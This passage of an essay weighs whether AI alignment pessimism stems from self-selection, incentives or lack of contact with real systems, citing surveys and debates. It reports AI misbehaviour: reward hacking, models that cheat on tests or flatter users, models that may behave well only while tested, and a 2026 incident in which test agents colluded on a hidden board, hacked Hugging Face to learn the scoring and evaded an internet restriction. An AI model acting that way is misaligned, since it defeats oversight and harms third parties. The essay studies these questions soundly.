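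This is a plausible account of how a lopsided literature could arise, but a literature can also be lopsided because one side is right. When a critic made Sempere's complaint about the forum LessWrong, where much of the case for pessimism first appeared, someone replied that it is also easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat. The critic answered that a huge amount of observation supports a round Earth, while the case for AI catastrophe is mostly theory. That seems right, and it affects how much we can infer from the number of arguments. Where people can check claims easily, they tend to discard bad arguments, so those that remain are probably good, but few arguments about superintelligent AI have been tested in this way.

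Arguments can also seem to have more support than they do. If ten people say that engineers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligent system, they may have reached that view independently, or nine of them may have heard it from the tenth. In the second case, an outsider who counts ten expert opinions is counting the same one ten times. Hardly anyone corrects for this by asking people where they got the idea.

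The imbalance may also be shrinking. Barnett and colleagues' reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is the kind of work that Sempere said was missing. A reader worried about selection of arguments can now partly correct for it by reading both.

Some pessimists claim that the filter works in the opposite direction, because people withhold the best arguments for danger. The most convincing way to show that someone could soon build a lethal AI might be to list the few problems they would need to solve and explain how to combine the solutions. Anyone who had such an argument and took it seriously would keep it private, since publishing it would help someone build the AI. People who rely on published arguments would therefore underestimate the risk.

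The claim is coherent, but an outsider can learn very little from it. She cannot tell a withheld argument from one that doesn't exist, and anybody losing a debate could say that the decisive point is too dangerous to share. A withheld argument would also mainly show that powerful AI is close. We could know how to build a dangerous system without knowing whether better training could make it safe, so the argument would matter to the first-order question only indirectly, because researchers would have less time. AI companies also keep plenty of technical work private, and some of it may be reassuring. Secrecy is a reason to be less confident in general, and it is hard to see why it should favour the pessimists.

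### Who leaves and who keeps quiet

Suppose an alignment researcher decides after three years that the problem will probably be solved. She has less reason to work on it, so she may take a job in another field, and she probably won't spend months writing up why she stopped worrying. Sceptics complain that nobody knows how many people have carefully studied the case for pessimism and rejected it, because people like her leave without explaining why. To find out, someone would have to trace former members of alignment organisations and fellowships and ask them why they left. Some will have left because they were less worried, but others because they had run out of money or given up hope.

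There is better evidence that hopeful people inside the field keep quiet. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through LessWrong. They asked respondents what they believed and what they thought the community as a whole believed. Respondents did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, but they were significantly more hopeful about making real progress before human-level AI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be. They also wrongly assumed that most of their colleagues expected such AI within five years.

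If the members of a group all think the others are gloomier than they are, gloomy people are probably doing more of the talking. A newcomer who relied on the community's most prominent posts would get a bleaker impression of its beliefs than a survey would give. In written comments, some respondents also described the field as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers. But the respondents had all stayed, so their answers cannot show whether others left because they had stopped worrying.

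Selection affects who stays in other fields as well as AI. One sceptic offered to bet that people who work on engineered pandemics, climate change, national defence or conservation, like alignment researchers, start out more worried than outsiders and rarely leave when the worry fades. He meant that alignment researchers' concern is not unusual. But his examples also show that little follows from this selection, because the fact that climate scientists chose their field and mostly stay in it is no reason to think the climate is stable.

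### Does pessimism pay?

Some critics also argue that people who work on AI safety have a strong financial and social interest in exaggerating the danger, because donors would stop funding them and journalists would stop calling if everyone decided that alignment was easy.

The usual reply to the claim that money explains pessimism is that nobody who wanted to be rich would choose a career in AI safety. This is a good reply to that claim. A person who can do technical safety research could usually earn far more at a large AI company, and many theorists at non-profits have turned down the higher pay. Their skills are in demand, so they would not be unemployed for long if the danger turned out to be small.

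The reply is weaker for status, and for people who have been in the field a long time. Someone who has spent fifteen years warning about AI has built her reputation and most of her friendships around the warning. Admitting she was wrong would be painful even if she could find a better-paid job the next day. This gives her a motive to stay worried, but it can't explain why she became worried when the field had little status to offer.

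This kind of explanation is also too easy to produce, since almost the same argument applies to developers who profit from playing danger down and to people who study nuclear war. A critic who uses it against pessimists is guessing about their motives until someone shows that pessimists' estimates changed when their rewards did, for example that researchers became more worried after a large donor began funding work on extinction.

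### Do people worry because they know more?

Some pessimists explain the pattern differently. They think that people who study alignment worry because they understand it, and that the optimism of other AI researchers is mostly ignorance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence by surveying 111 people with training or experience in AI. (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

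Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth responded. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements that Field had based on objections AI researchers raised in earlier interviews. They then read a short text and rated the statements again.

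The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People with what Field calls the "AI as a controllable tool" view thought that future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted human-level AI sooner. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. At least a fifth of the whole sample gave answers from both clusters, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

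One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system designed to cure cancer and one designed to win at chess would both do better if they stayed switched on and acquired more computing power. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of this idea, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it.

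The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

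That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The average answers also look odd if ignorance is the explanation. Respondents used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
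|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Self-preservation is the standard example of instrumental convergence, and the three groups nearly agree on that statement. Many academics seem to accept the idea without knowing its name, and they still think the risks are overstated. They probably disagree with safety researchers about something else, such as whether people could stop a system that tried to preserve itself.

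The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. People who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that other people are sceptical because they know too little about it. People may have become worried because they read about instrumental convergence, or read about it because they were already worried. They may also have made friends in a community that taught them both the vocabulary and the worry. This third explanation is plausible because most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

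Field's reading exercise could in principle have separated these explanations, because it randomly assigned each person one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention extinction. If learning about the danger causes worry, those who read a warning should have become more worried than those who read the news article. There was a slight trend towards concern, but no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes worry, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey and the reading took them less than five minutes, which is too short to learn much about alignment.

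Before the Harvard talk, audience members who had read a great deal about the danger were no more worried than those who had read little. But everyone there had chosen to attend. If either long study or anxiety was enough to bring someone to the talk, study and worry could look unrelated among those who came, even if study does make people worry.

For a better test, researchers could choose students by lottery for an oversubscribed alignment course and survey all the applicants at the start and a year later. If worry leads people to study, applicants would be more worried than their colleagues at the start, and if study causes worry, those who won a place would become more worried than those who didn't. The researchers would have to follow up with dropouts, who may be the ones who found the arguments weak. They could also give some students the reading material, including the best counterarguments,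 without introducing them to each other. If only the students who met became more worried, that would suggest that social contact mattered more than the arguments.

### Superforecasters in 2022

Another way to look for the effects of selection is to compare AI experts with people who are good at prediction in general. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for several months in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The participants included experts on various global dangers, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. They made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The discussions barely narrowed the gap.

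These figures are dated, but people still cite them, sometimes in a way that illustrates Sempere's point about how claims spread. IDM's 2026 article *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's estimate near 3% and doesn't mention that the superforecasters' figure was about eight times lower.

Sceptics attribute the gap to selection. They argue that people who put the chance of disaster well under 1% don't bother to become AI safety experts, so the experts were bound to be more worried than the superforecasters. The reply is that selection would affect the superforecasters too. A forecaster who became convinced that AI might well kill everyone would have a strong reason to leave forecasting to work on AI safety. The forecasters who remained would then be unusually relaxed about AI, and the gap would be no evidence of which group was right.

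Nobody has counted how many forecasters made that move, but it matters which forecasters you ask. A member of Samotsvety, another group with a strong record, said his colleagues expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did. Someone else said that the tournament's experts knew about AI in general, but that many did not seem to have thought about extinction much more than an ordinary AI researcher. He later became less sure of this. If he was right at first, the experts had not joined the field out of fear, and selection into safety work can't explain their estimates.

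There is also a reason to doubt the superforecasters that is unrelated to who they are. They earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where predicting little change is often right. Imagine a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. On average it takes 50 years to happen, and until it does, a forecaster who says 0% every year will have a better record than one who says 2%. A habit of predicting little change could have made the superforecasters less accurate on AI, and the results of their shorter-range predictions are some evidence of whether it did.

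The tournament is a poor test of the self-selection charge in any case, because an expert who gives extinction a 3% chance is far less pessimistic than a theorist who expects alignment to fail. Even if selection explained the whole difference between 0.38% and 3%, most of the gap to the theorists' estimates would remain unexplained.

### Researchers outside the community

The obvious way to avoid this selection effect is to survey people who never joined the worried community. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the results, which appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the survey, gives more detail. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after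 removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%, double the figure of a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These people write papers about machine learning and mostly have no connection with the alignment community, so selection into that community can't explain their worry. Other surveys have found similar concern. In one, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though an optimist about alignment might want that too.

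But the AI Impacts figures don't support the theorists' pessimism either. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes below 25%, whereas someone who thinks alignment will probably fail, and that failure would be fatal, should put it above 50% if nothing stops the companies. Concern about AI is widespread outside the alignment community, but confident pessimism is much rarer. Selection could explain that difference, but so could the theorists' arguments, if they are good and most researchers haven't studied them.

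All this assumes that the people who replied resemble those who didn't, and nine out of ten didn't. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance were about 760 people, roughly 4% of those invited. Critics suspect that researchers who find the subject silly delete the email. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* found one researcher who did something close to this in the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them reflected the perspective of people who fear for human survival, and objected that some asked him to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions never specified how extinction was supposed to happen. Margaret Mitchell, then chief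 ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond either, but only because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

Refusals like Dietterich's bias the results, while refusals like Mitchell's need not, so it matters how common each kind is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions. If that is right, if all of them would have answered zero, and if the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which is hardly any change. The last assumption is the weak point, since a researcher who finds the topic boring may ignore the email without objecting to the survey.

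AI Impacts has a better argument, based on its 2023 data. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered one question continued to the end, so few people can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. More importantly, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have answered a survey because they were frightened of it. This makes it very unlikely that worried volunteers produced the headline figure. It also gives little support to the idea that researchers are calm only because they haven't thought about the danger, since those who had thought little about it were no calmer than the rest.

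A sample of AI researchers is selected in other ways, too. Every group of experts is self-selected, because people choose to become experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may contain too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, since they are more likely to go into AI. It isn't clear which way this would bias estimates of risk. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may be more afraid of it, but someone who has built a career on it may not want to believe that it is dangerous. AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

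### Good reasons and temperament

Suppose a hundred engineers look at the plans for a new dam. Ten think they see a flaw and start a campaign, and the other ninety go back to work. Everyone in the campaign believes the dam is unsafe, and selection fully explains why they all agree. But if the plans had been sound, fewer engineers would have seen a flaw, and the campaign would have been smaller or never started. Suppose instead that the ten joined because they are nervous people who have always disliked dams. They would have started the same campaign whatever the plans looked like.

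Both campaigns consist of worried people who selected themselves, but only the nervous engineers formed their belief in a way that doesn't track the truth. Their agreement is debunked only if temperament led them to join. If people joined because good reasons had worried them, their agreement is still evidence, although a listener should also consider the ninety who looked at the same plans and weren't alarmed. A critic who uses self-selection against theorists therefore has to show that something other than good reasons made them worried, not just that worried people join the field.

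In a survey by Berg and colleagues, alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions strongly, and the difference was larger than for any other personality trait measured. Respondents' scores on personality and moral values also predicted their opinions about alignment better than chance. This is what we'd expect if anxious people drift into alignment research. But most respondents were under 30, and young people tend to score higher on neuroticism anyway. The best predictor of whether someone supported pausing AI development was how much they valued liberty, which has little to do with anxiety. The leaders of alignment organisations were also strikingly optimistic by temperament.

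Even a clear link between anxiety and pessimism would not show that the pessimism is mistaken. An anxious person may be quicker to notice a real danger, and someone whose anxiety draws her to a question can still answer it carefully. Changes in people's estimates after they joined would be more informative. One alignment researcher describes himself as an optimist who became steadily more pessimistic once he was working on the problem full-time. His temperament when he joined can't easily explain that, though his new colleagues might. David Dalrymple, by contrast, sharply cut his estimate of the chance of extinction and went on working on AI risk. If changes like his are common, theorists are responding to evidence. If estimates almost never fall except among people who are about to leave, outsiders should give much less weight to the agreement of those who remain.

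## Are theorists pessimistic because they lack contact with real systems?

The incentive and self-selection charges both describe something that pushes people towards a conclusion. Critics who say theorists lack contact with real systems claim only that the theorists are missing evidence. A doctor who learned about a disease from textbooks thirty years ago and has never treated a patient with it will make mistakes that a week on the ward would correct, even if she is clever and honest and has nothing to gain from being wrong.

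This makes the charge that theorists lack contact with real systems easier to test than the other two. Nobody can undo a theorist's career or choice of friends, but anyone can show her experimental results. If she changes her mind, the critic was right about her. If she already knew the results, missing evidence can't explain her pessimism, and the critic has to argue that she misread them. They are then arguing about how hard alignment is rather than where her belief came from.

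### Predictions about today's models

Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize earns money by helping to make AI more capable, made the strongest recent version of this charge in November 2025. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes predictions about systems people can examine now. They argue that if training gives an AI motives its makers can't foresee, this should be visible in today's models. Yet millions of people use those models in situations that never came up in training, and people rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about systems that nobody has built.

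They also complain that pessimists explain friendly behaviour away. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a model's claim to be friendly is very little evidence of what is going on inside it, because its makers trained it to say such things. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could cast suspicion on anyone this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody would take the idea seriously without a specific reason to think so.

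The comparison between an AI and a colleague is weaker than it looks. You learn something about a colleague when she brings cookies because she didn't have to bring them. You would learn much less if your employer had dismissed everyone who failed to bring cookies, and AI companies select for friendly behaviour in roughly that way. But you would still learn something about her character if she drove you to hospital at three in the morning, because that was never a condition of her job. Likewise, an AI's friendly behaviour is stronger evidence the less it resembles what the company trained for. Barnett and colleagues are right that models often face new situations, so the models' good behaviour is some evidence, though probably weaker than a human colleague's would be.

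A more serious complaint is that nothing seems to count against the theory. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make models this capable behave well, and have treated each new result as compatible with what they had already said. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that cheat on coding tasks or flatter their users as support for their view.

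If misbehaviour is evidence for pessimism, a fall in misbehaviour should reassure pessimists at least slightly. It can still be reasonable to give good and bad behaviour different weight, since a pupil who cheats while the teacher is watching tells you more about himself than one who doesn't. In a line-by-line reply to the essay, S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying there is a decent chance that companies will gain control over chatbots that drive users into psychosis, using patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Yudkowsky deserves credit for saying this in advance, since nobody can accuse him of inventing the explanation afterwards. But if he would treat the removal of every visible fault as concealment, it is hard to see what evidence a company could offer to reassure him.

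Yudkowsky and Soares know about the same chatbots as their critics but draw the opposite lesson from them, so the disagreement isn't really due to a lack of contact with real systems. It is part of the wider dispute about what counts as evidence.

A theory can also be true before anyone can test it. Someone who claimed before the invention of the telescope that the planets were other worlds would have had little evidence. Her listeners could reasonably have thought the idea unlikely, but they had no evidence against it. A failed prediction would have given them some. So it matters whether the pessimists' theory predicted that models like today's would be openly hostile. Barnett and colleagues think that is what it most naturally predicts, and pessimists deny it.

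### The case for experiments

Many people who take the danger seriously also want more experiments. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues from intellectual history that most fields make almost no progress without a constant supply of new evidence, and that alignment is very likely to be the same. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues more specifically that there are so many possible AI systems, and so many ways they could fail, that someone reasoning without experiments may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

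Anthropic adds that safety researchers need to work on the most powerful models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques don't work on small models at all. The company admits that this creates a difficult trade-off, because research on powerful models could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that this research is necessary, since it sells such models, but that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

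A programmer who replied to an essay by Soares gave an example of what people learn by training a model themselves. The programmer rewarded a language model whenever a second model, the evaluator, answered "yes" to questions about the first model's text. But the evaluator was more likely to answer "yes" if the text contained that word. The first model became slightly more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and finally wrote nothing but "yes".

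The standard safeguard against this is to penalise a model for drifting too far from its original version. It failed here because the original model also assigns a high probability to a sixth yes after five in a row. As the output became stranger, the original model rated it as more likely, so the penalty did too little to stop the drift.

The programmer ranked four remedies. The programmer thought the usual one, stopping training before the model collapses, was the worst, because by then the model has already partly learned the wrong goal. Averaging the trained model with the original works better, but it still means building a misaligned model and then repairing it. The programmer preferred to change the training itself, either by measuring drift in a way that repetition can't distort or by rewarding the steps towards a good result as well as the result.

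It is hard to imagine anyone figuring all this out without working on a real system. Theorists had long warned that an AI might satisfy the letter of its instructions and not the intention, but nobody could have learned from that warning alone that the standard safeguard has a flaw, or how to fix it. This fault, however, was easy to spot because the output was gibberish. A more capable model might satisfy the evaluator in a way that a human reader wouldn't notice, and the programmer's experience is a weaker guide to that problem.

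Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worries about AI takeover, wrote in a 2022 forum discussion that the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce that risk would be empirical. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research. The main exception was the Alignment Research Center's, and she noted that its founder is her husband. She valued the theory that first identified the problem, but compared its share of the eventual credit to the roughly 10% stake that a founding chief executive still has in a company that has grown large.

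Cotra was not very happy with the experiments either, because she thought many of the people running them didn't share her view of the problem and so worked on less central difficulties. Another participant went further and said that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment. Cotra replied that early work, such as getting models to find faults in each other's answers, won't change anyone's picture of the problem, but it builds skills and tools that companies will need when the answers become dangerous. She prefers experiments to theory and is still quite fearful, so more contact with experiments need not make a theorist an optimist.

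### What today's systems can't test

Pessimists reply that today's systems are too weak to test the claim that matters. S.K. argues that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Current models can probably also tell when someone is testing them. If so, even a badly misaligned model might behave well for now, so its good behaviour is only weak evidence that a stronger model would also behave well.

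Anthropic concedes much of this, even though it is committed to experiments. It describes scenarios ranging from optimistic ones, in which existing techniques are already largely sufficient, to pessimistic ones, in which alignment is essentially impossible. It warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Years of close contact with well-behaved models might therefore not reveal which scenario we are in.

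However, this reply lets pessimists discount good news indefinitely. Barnett and colleagues would point to the intermediate systems that they expect people to learn from. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its AI step by step and still loses control. One generation is misaligned, but nobody notices because the researchers can no longer read its reasoning, and the next generation is worse. A fictional story can't show that events would go this way, but it describes how people could lose control through gradual improvement, without a sudden jump in ability. The forecasters also admit that their story would be much more hopeful if models still did most of their reasoning in honest, readable English. People can check whether models continue to do so as they improve, so contact with real systems should give both sides evidence on this point.

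Soares objects for a different reason. He thinks modern AI developers are good at making systems work but don't understand how they work. They assemble enormous networks, train them on vast amounts of data and keep whatever performs best. A person could do this for years and become very skilled without learning what goes on inside the networks. If Soares is right, working with real systems gives lab researchers confidence in their methods but little ability to predict what will happen when they apply those methods to a new kind of system.

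Soares's example is Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as an error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. He also imagines testing whether Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town while everyone watches. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so you can't infer from his good conduct what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that could seize power would be in a situation that no laboratory test had reproduced.

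The programmer who described the "yes" problem answered Soares with the example of the Wright brothers. When the brothers found that the published data on wings were unreliable, they built a wind tunnel, tested more than two hundred designs and made over a thousand glides in their 1902 season. By the end of that season they could steer, and they added an engine only after that. They came to understand flight by building better gliders, and they could not have solved steering before they had a capable glider.

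This is a good answer to the idea that engineers don't gain understanding from their work, but a worse one to the problem of the first real attempt. Air flows over a glider's wing much as it flows over a powered aeroplane's, so what the brothers learned carried over, and if it hadn't, they would have crashed only one aeroplane. Soares expects much less to carry over from weak AI to strong AI, and pointing out that he has never trained a large model can't settle whether he is right.

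Giving theorists more contact with real systems also poses a practical problem. If only very powerful systems can provide the decisive evidence, someone has to build them to get it. One reader of an essay urging more empiricism about AI risk drew this conclusion, and suggested that the race between AI companies was improving humanity's chances by producing data. A pessimist would reply that building such systems to gather evidence could cause the disaster that the evidence is meant to help prevent.

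### The certainty trough

The charge that theorists lack contact with real systems assumes that people who know a technology well have the most accurate view of it. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) considered the related assumption that people close to a technology trust it while ignorant people fear it. He called this an oversimplification and proposed a more complicated pattern.

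In MacKenzie's pattern, the people who produce the knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain about it. People one step removed, who are committed to the technology and use this knowledge but don't produce it, are the least uncertain. Outsiders who distrust the institutions involved, or favour a rival technology, are the most uncertain. If you plot uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, and this dip is the trough. MacKenzie had previously studied nuclear missile guidance, where the pattern could arise because an officer who reads a missile's accuracy figure in a briefing doesn't see the assumptions the engineer made in calculating it.

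Climate scientists sometimes say similar things about their own work. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, Katharine Hayhoe, then co-director of a climate research centre in Texas, says that the more you know about climate models, "the less you trust them". She and her colleagues still rely on the models, partly because they can run them on past climates and compare the results with what happened. Alignment researchers can compare their predictions with the behaviour of today's AI, but they have no past superintelligence to test them against.

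Lab researchers who train and test models are the producers here. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, they should be less confident than the executives, investors and product teams who hear about their results. Hubinger fits this prediction better than Leike does. The pattern also suggests that outsiders should be most wary of confidence from people who can quote the audit results but have never designed an audit.

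Theorists look most like MacKenzie's outsiders, since many of them distrust the companies and wish they would stop. The match is imperfect because MacKenzie was writing about uncertainty, whereas the best-known theorists are very sure that current methods will fail. One could also treat the theory of AI doom as the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares would then be its producers, and readers who accept their arguments without looking for gaps would be one step removed. We would expect those readers to be more certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, but there is little room for that, because the two are already certain enough to call their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

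Myanna Lahsen found further complications when she interviewed and observed climate modellers. It was hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users, because several groups contributed to each kind of model. Modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at identifying the shortcomings of their own models. AI companies probably have both problems. A researcher who trains a model may rely on another team's safety tests, and so produce one kind of knowledge while using another. Researchers who have worked on a model for a long time may also overlook flaws that an outsider would quickly notice.

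Working closely with current AI models gives researchers useful doubts but also blind spots. The argument is about superintelligence, which nobody has worked with, so lab researchers also have to extrapolate from the models they know.

### The events of summer 2026

In July 2026 real systems provided much more dramatic evidence than either camp had been arguing about. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents, which are AI models that can take actions on a computer by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's own report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

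METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

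An optimist can fit this attack into her view fairly easily. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, and their examples included reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. An attack aimed at a scoring system is close to that. People discovered it, outsiders investigated it, and OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Optimists expect faults to be found and fixed in roughly this way, although this fault was a very large one.

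A pessimist will notice instead that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and that hundreds of them cooperated despite measures meant to keep them apart. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI had worked out what its agents had done. If the agents had been capable of something worse, a delay of several days might have mattered a great deal. The first response also didn't end such episodes. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

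The incident should make both optimists and pessimists revise their views. It is now harder to say that models misbehave only in rare, isolated lapses, and Barnett and colleagues' remark that people rarely catch AIs plotting looks less reassuring than it did in 2025. It is also harder to argue, as some pessimists do, that today's systems are too weak to teach us much. These agents were strong enough to do serious harm but too weak to get away with it. They are therefore an example of the intermediate systems that optimists said we would learn from, and we now have a chance to find out whether the lessons last.

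In the same period, Anthropic reported a contrary result. It gave ten alignment failures to AI systems working as automated researchers, and they mitigated all ten. This is excellent news for an optimist, because it suggests AI could speed up the search for remedies as well as the growth of the problem.

Pessimists can reply that a company can only set a failure as a task if somebody has already found it, and the failures they fear most are those nobody has noticed or that a system is hiding. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily remove its cause, and Anthropic was reporting on its own systems.

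*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most hopeful about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. It proposes using a great deal of that work to help safely automate the rest, which it calls conceptual alignment research and which can't be checked in either way. Success on ten known failures supports the first step of this plan but is little evidence for the second.

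Empirical and conceptual research may be harder to separate than this suggests. In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter described looking up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals and finding very different figures. The commenter then imagined "Emma the Empirical Fundamentalist", who refuses to do any conceptual work. Emma would struggle even with an ordinary question like this, because someone has to decide what each experiment measured before the figures are useful. Similarly, when an automated researcher reports a fix, someone has to decide whether it changed the model's motives or only its behaviour in the test, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

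Contact with real systems doesn't seem to have led optimists and pessimists to agree. Hubinger and Fraser both work at companies that build AI, and both were speaking after the Hugging Face attack. Yet after Coxon resigned in September, Hubinger shared his alarm and Fraser, who works at Meta, did not. Their remarks weren't mainly about the attack, and they may have changed their minds a little in private, but they clearly still disagreed.

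Leike and Hubinger are an even better comparison, because both can study the same models at Anthropic. They differ mainly in how much those models reassure them about later ones. If contact pushed opinion strongly in one direction, we would expect people in such similar positions to agree more. Two people can't settle the matter, and selection affects who takes these jobs, but the many frightened employees of AI companies are further evidence against the idea that contact cures pessimism.

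The charge is still fair against a theorist who makes claims about present models without looking at them. To find out whether it is fair against other theorists, researchers could ask theorists and lab researchers to predict the results of the next experiment. For instance, both groups could write down how many of the same ten remedies they expect to still work on a much more capable model, and Anthropic could then test them. If the theorists' predictions were consistently worse, that would be good evidence that they were missing something lab researchers learn from their work. If both groups predicted equally well and still disagreed about superintelligence, lack of contact would not explain the disagreement.

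## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

A listener who is convinced that money or friends helped shape someone's view of alignment still has to decide whether that is a reason to doubt it. Philosophers have studied this question mostly through examples unrelated to AI, and the best known is about a choice of university.

### Cohen's choice of university

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, because anyone who knows what the words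 mean can tell that it is true. "Ophthalmologists are ill-humored" is synthetic, because you would also have to know something about ophthalmologists to tell whether it is true. W. V. Quine, Harvard's most famous philosopher at the time, doubted that the distinction was real.

Students at both universities knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, quotes him as finding this "disturbing", because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

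In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, Cohen illustrates his worry about beliefs that come from upbringing with a story about identical twins separated at birth. One grows up Presbyterian and the other Catholic. When they meet at the age of twenty, each has already heard the other's arguments and learned how to answer them. Then each realises that if their families had been swapped, she would almost certainly hold her sister's religion. Neither has heard a new argument, but Cohen thinks it should now be harder for both to keep their beliefs. He adds that people without a twin have the same problem, because they can easily imagine one.

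Cohen allows that each sister may have thought hard about her faith and found good grounds for it. But only upbringing explains why one is Catholic and the other Presbyterian, and neither can honestly say that her own grounds are better. By contrast, someone who would have believed the Earth was flat if her parents had taught her so can still say that the evidence for a round Earth is overwhelming.

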